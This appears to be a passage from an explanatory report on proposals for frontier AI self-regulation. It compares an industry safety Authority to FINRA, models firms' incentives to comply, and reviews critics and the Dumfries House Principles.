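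On 29 September the White House then unveiled its own scheme, an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six executives signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that accepted it. The companies agreed to internal and external audits and to scrutiny by their boards. The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding. The Authority could end up certifying the auditors the accord calls for, or companies could decide that the accord makes the Authority unnecessary.

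### How FINRA controls stockbrokers

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms. It also licenses securities professionals, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members' fees pay for this work.

A firm that wants to sell securities to the American public generally has to join FINRA. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member that breaks the rules, and an expelled firm can no longer sell securities to the public. The SEC supervises FINRA, has to approve most changes to its rules, and hears firms' appeals against its penalties.

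| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The three companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that sell securities to the public | Voluntary testing at first, later a condition of release in the US | Not settled, and no law would require it |
| Board | Public representatives outnumber those from industry | Majority independent | Not set out |
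| Checks | Examines firms and monitors markets | Tests models before release | Sets standards for tests and auditors |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Loss of the US market, once testing is compulsory | Not set out |
| Supervision | SEC | Federal government | None |

Whether companies would bind one another depends mainly on the Authority's membership, penalties and supervision. In the earlier safeguard example, adopting the safeguard cost a company 4 units and brought every company 2, so each company was 2 units better off not adopting it. If the Authority fined members 3 units for not adopting the safeguard, each member would be 1 unit better off adopting it, whatever the others did. But if auditors caught only half of the members that didn't adopt it, the average fine would fall to 1.5 units, and members would again be better off not adopting it.

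Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who thought FINRA's fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply.

An AI company could also avoid the fine by leaving the Authority. If all five companies adopt the safeguard, each is 6 units better off, but a company that leaves and drops the safeguard is 8 units better off. Membership would therefore have to be worth more than 2 units to keep that company in the Authority. A stockbroker that left its own association would lose its whole business, because the law makes membership compulsory. The Authority would have to rely on customers instead. If banks and hospitals bought only certified models, and each member gained 3 units of business as a result, staying would be worth 9 units and leaving 8.

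Government supervision is meant to prevent members from writing rules that suit themselves. It could also strengthen the companies' position under antitrust law.

The plan reported in September included none of these three features, so it resembled MLCommons, which publishes a common safety test, more than FINRA. The companies could still partly bind themselves by contract, for instance by promising to publish every audit or pay a penalty. The nuclear industry's INPO cannot close a plant either, but a federal regulator backs it.

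### Whether AI companies should police themselves

Supporters of self-regulation emphasise speed. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves on a different timetable from federal rulemaking. Hassabis expected to update the tests about every three months at first, which would be hard for an agency that has to consult the public on each new rule. A year before that article, the Examiner had published an attack on FINRA and similar bodies, calling them opaque and unaccountable.

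Another argument for involving the companies is their expertise. Nguyen and colleagues, who include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, observe that the people able to test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector. The lack of federal rules makes involving the companies more pressing. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model for AI but thinks a similar body may be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration will allow. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, preferred Hassabis's idea to direct government regulation of frontier models.

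Most of this support was for a body with federal oversight. Nadella, Sacks and others endorsed Hassabis's proposal two months before it became public that the companies planned to proceed without the government. They may be less supportive of the private version.

Several critics reject self-regulation. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called it "not viable" because of conflicts of interest, and Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had a narrower objection. He understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but wanted independent audits of companies' compliance and a precise plan for making the rules mandatory.

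Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that gave poor ratings risked losing the customer. FINRA's record adds to this concern. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but applied the label to no firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which has some reason to find fault because it advises law firms that work on securities disputes, found at least 13 firms that it believed should have had the label.

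A majority of independent board members would only partly help, because members from outside the industry can also develop conflicts of interest. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose dividing the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as safe, companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would carry out the tests. Companies would also have to commit money and model access together, for several years at a time, so they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

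This would be a better design than a body that three developers fund and run, but it depends on someone else paying for the standards. It also leaves a technical problem because a model can change after it is certified. If a developer releases a certified model in March and gives it the ability to send emails and make purchases in April, the March result is weak evidence of the risk in May. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying how a company monitors its models over time instead of certifying a single version.

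Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Gomez could be right about the incentives, but Cohere also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with those developers, and it might have to change more than most because its safety policy scored lowest of the twelve that the SaferAI researchers rated.

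Audits cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If an audit cost $5 million, a company earning $10 billion a year would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while one earning $20 million would spend 25%. Hassabis's proposal would avoid much of this problem by exempting models below the frontier thresholds. A small company whose model crossed a threshold would lose the exemption, and the three companies might have a large say in setting the thresholds.

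Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, could have trouble following rules that other companies find easy. If the Authority required members to withdraw a model within a day of discovering that it could help make a biological weapon, OpenAI could switch off access to its own model, but an open-weight developer could not recall copies already downloaded. Such a rule would have a sound safety justification, because those copies would be dangerous, but it would also remove some of the cheapest competitors to the companies that wrote it. Hassabis wanted open-source representatives on the board, where they could at least object to a rule before it took effect.

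The Authority would also have no power over developers that did not join. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a certified model refused to help someone, that person could use a model like Kimi K3 instead. Hassabis's mandatory stage would cover foreign models released in the US, but only a government could impose it.

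Bengio's and Gomez's objections are hard to satisfy together. Compulsory rules would meet much of Bengio's concern, but if the leading companies controlled those rules, Gomez would have more reason to worry. A supervised body with an independent board could partly satisfy both, which is why the loss of federal oversight weakened the plan so much.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, place much lighter demands on companies. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September to consider whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, then arranged further confidential talks.

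Nobody signed the Dumfries House Principles. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reported that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had agreed to the ten principles. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from those companies, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, as contributors, and an employee can help write a principle without committing the company to follow it. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, notes that the document has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement.

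Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, humans should be accountable for it, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. The principles also include "prudence at the frontier", which is the most relevant to risks that one company cannot remove alone. Two developers could both claim to be prudent even if one tested a new model for three months and the other for three days. A standard of the kind the Authority plans could specify which tests developers should run before release and who is qualified to check them.

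The foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, and its announcement does not mention anyone who would check what companies do. George Osborne of OpenAI welcomed the principles and said that safety should set the pace of progress. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to put the principles into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by continuing to test and monitor the system as it changes.
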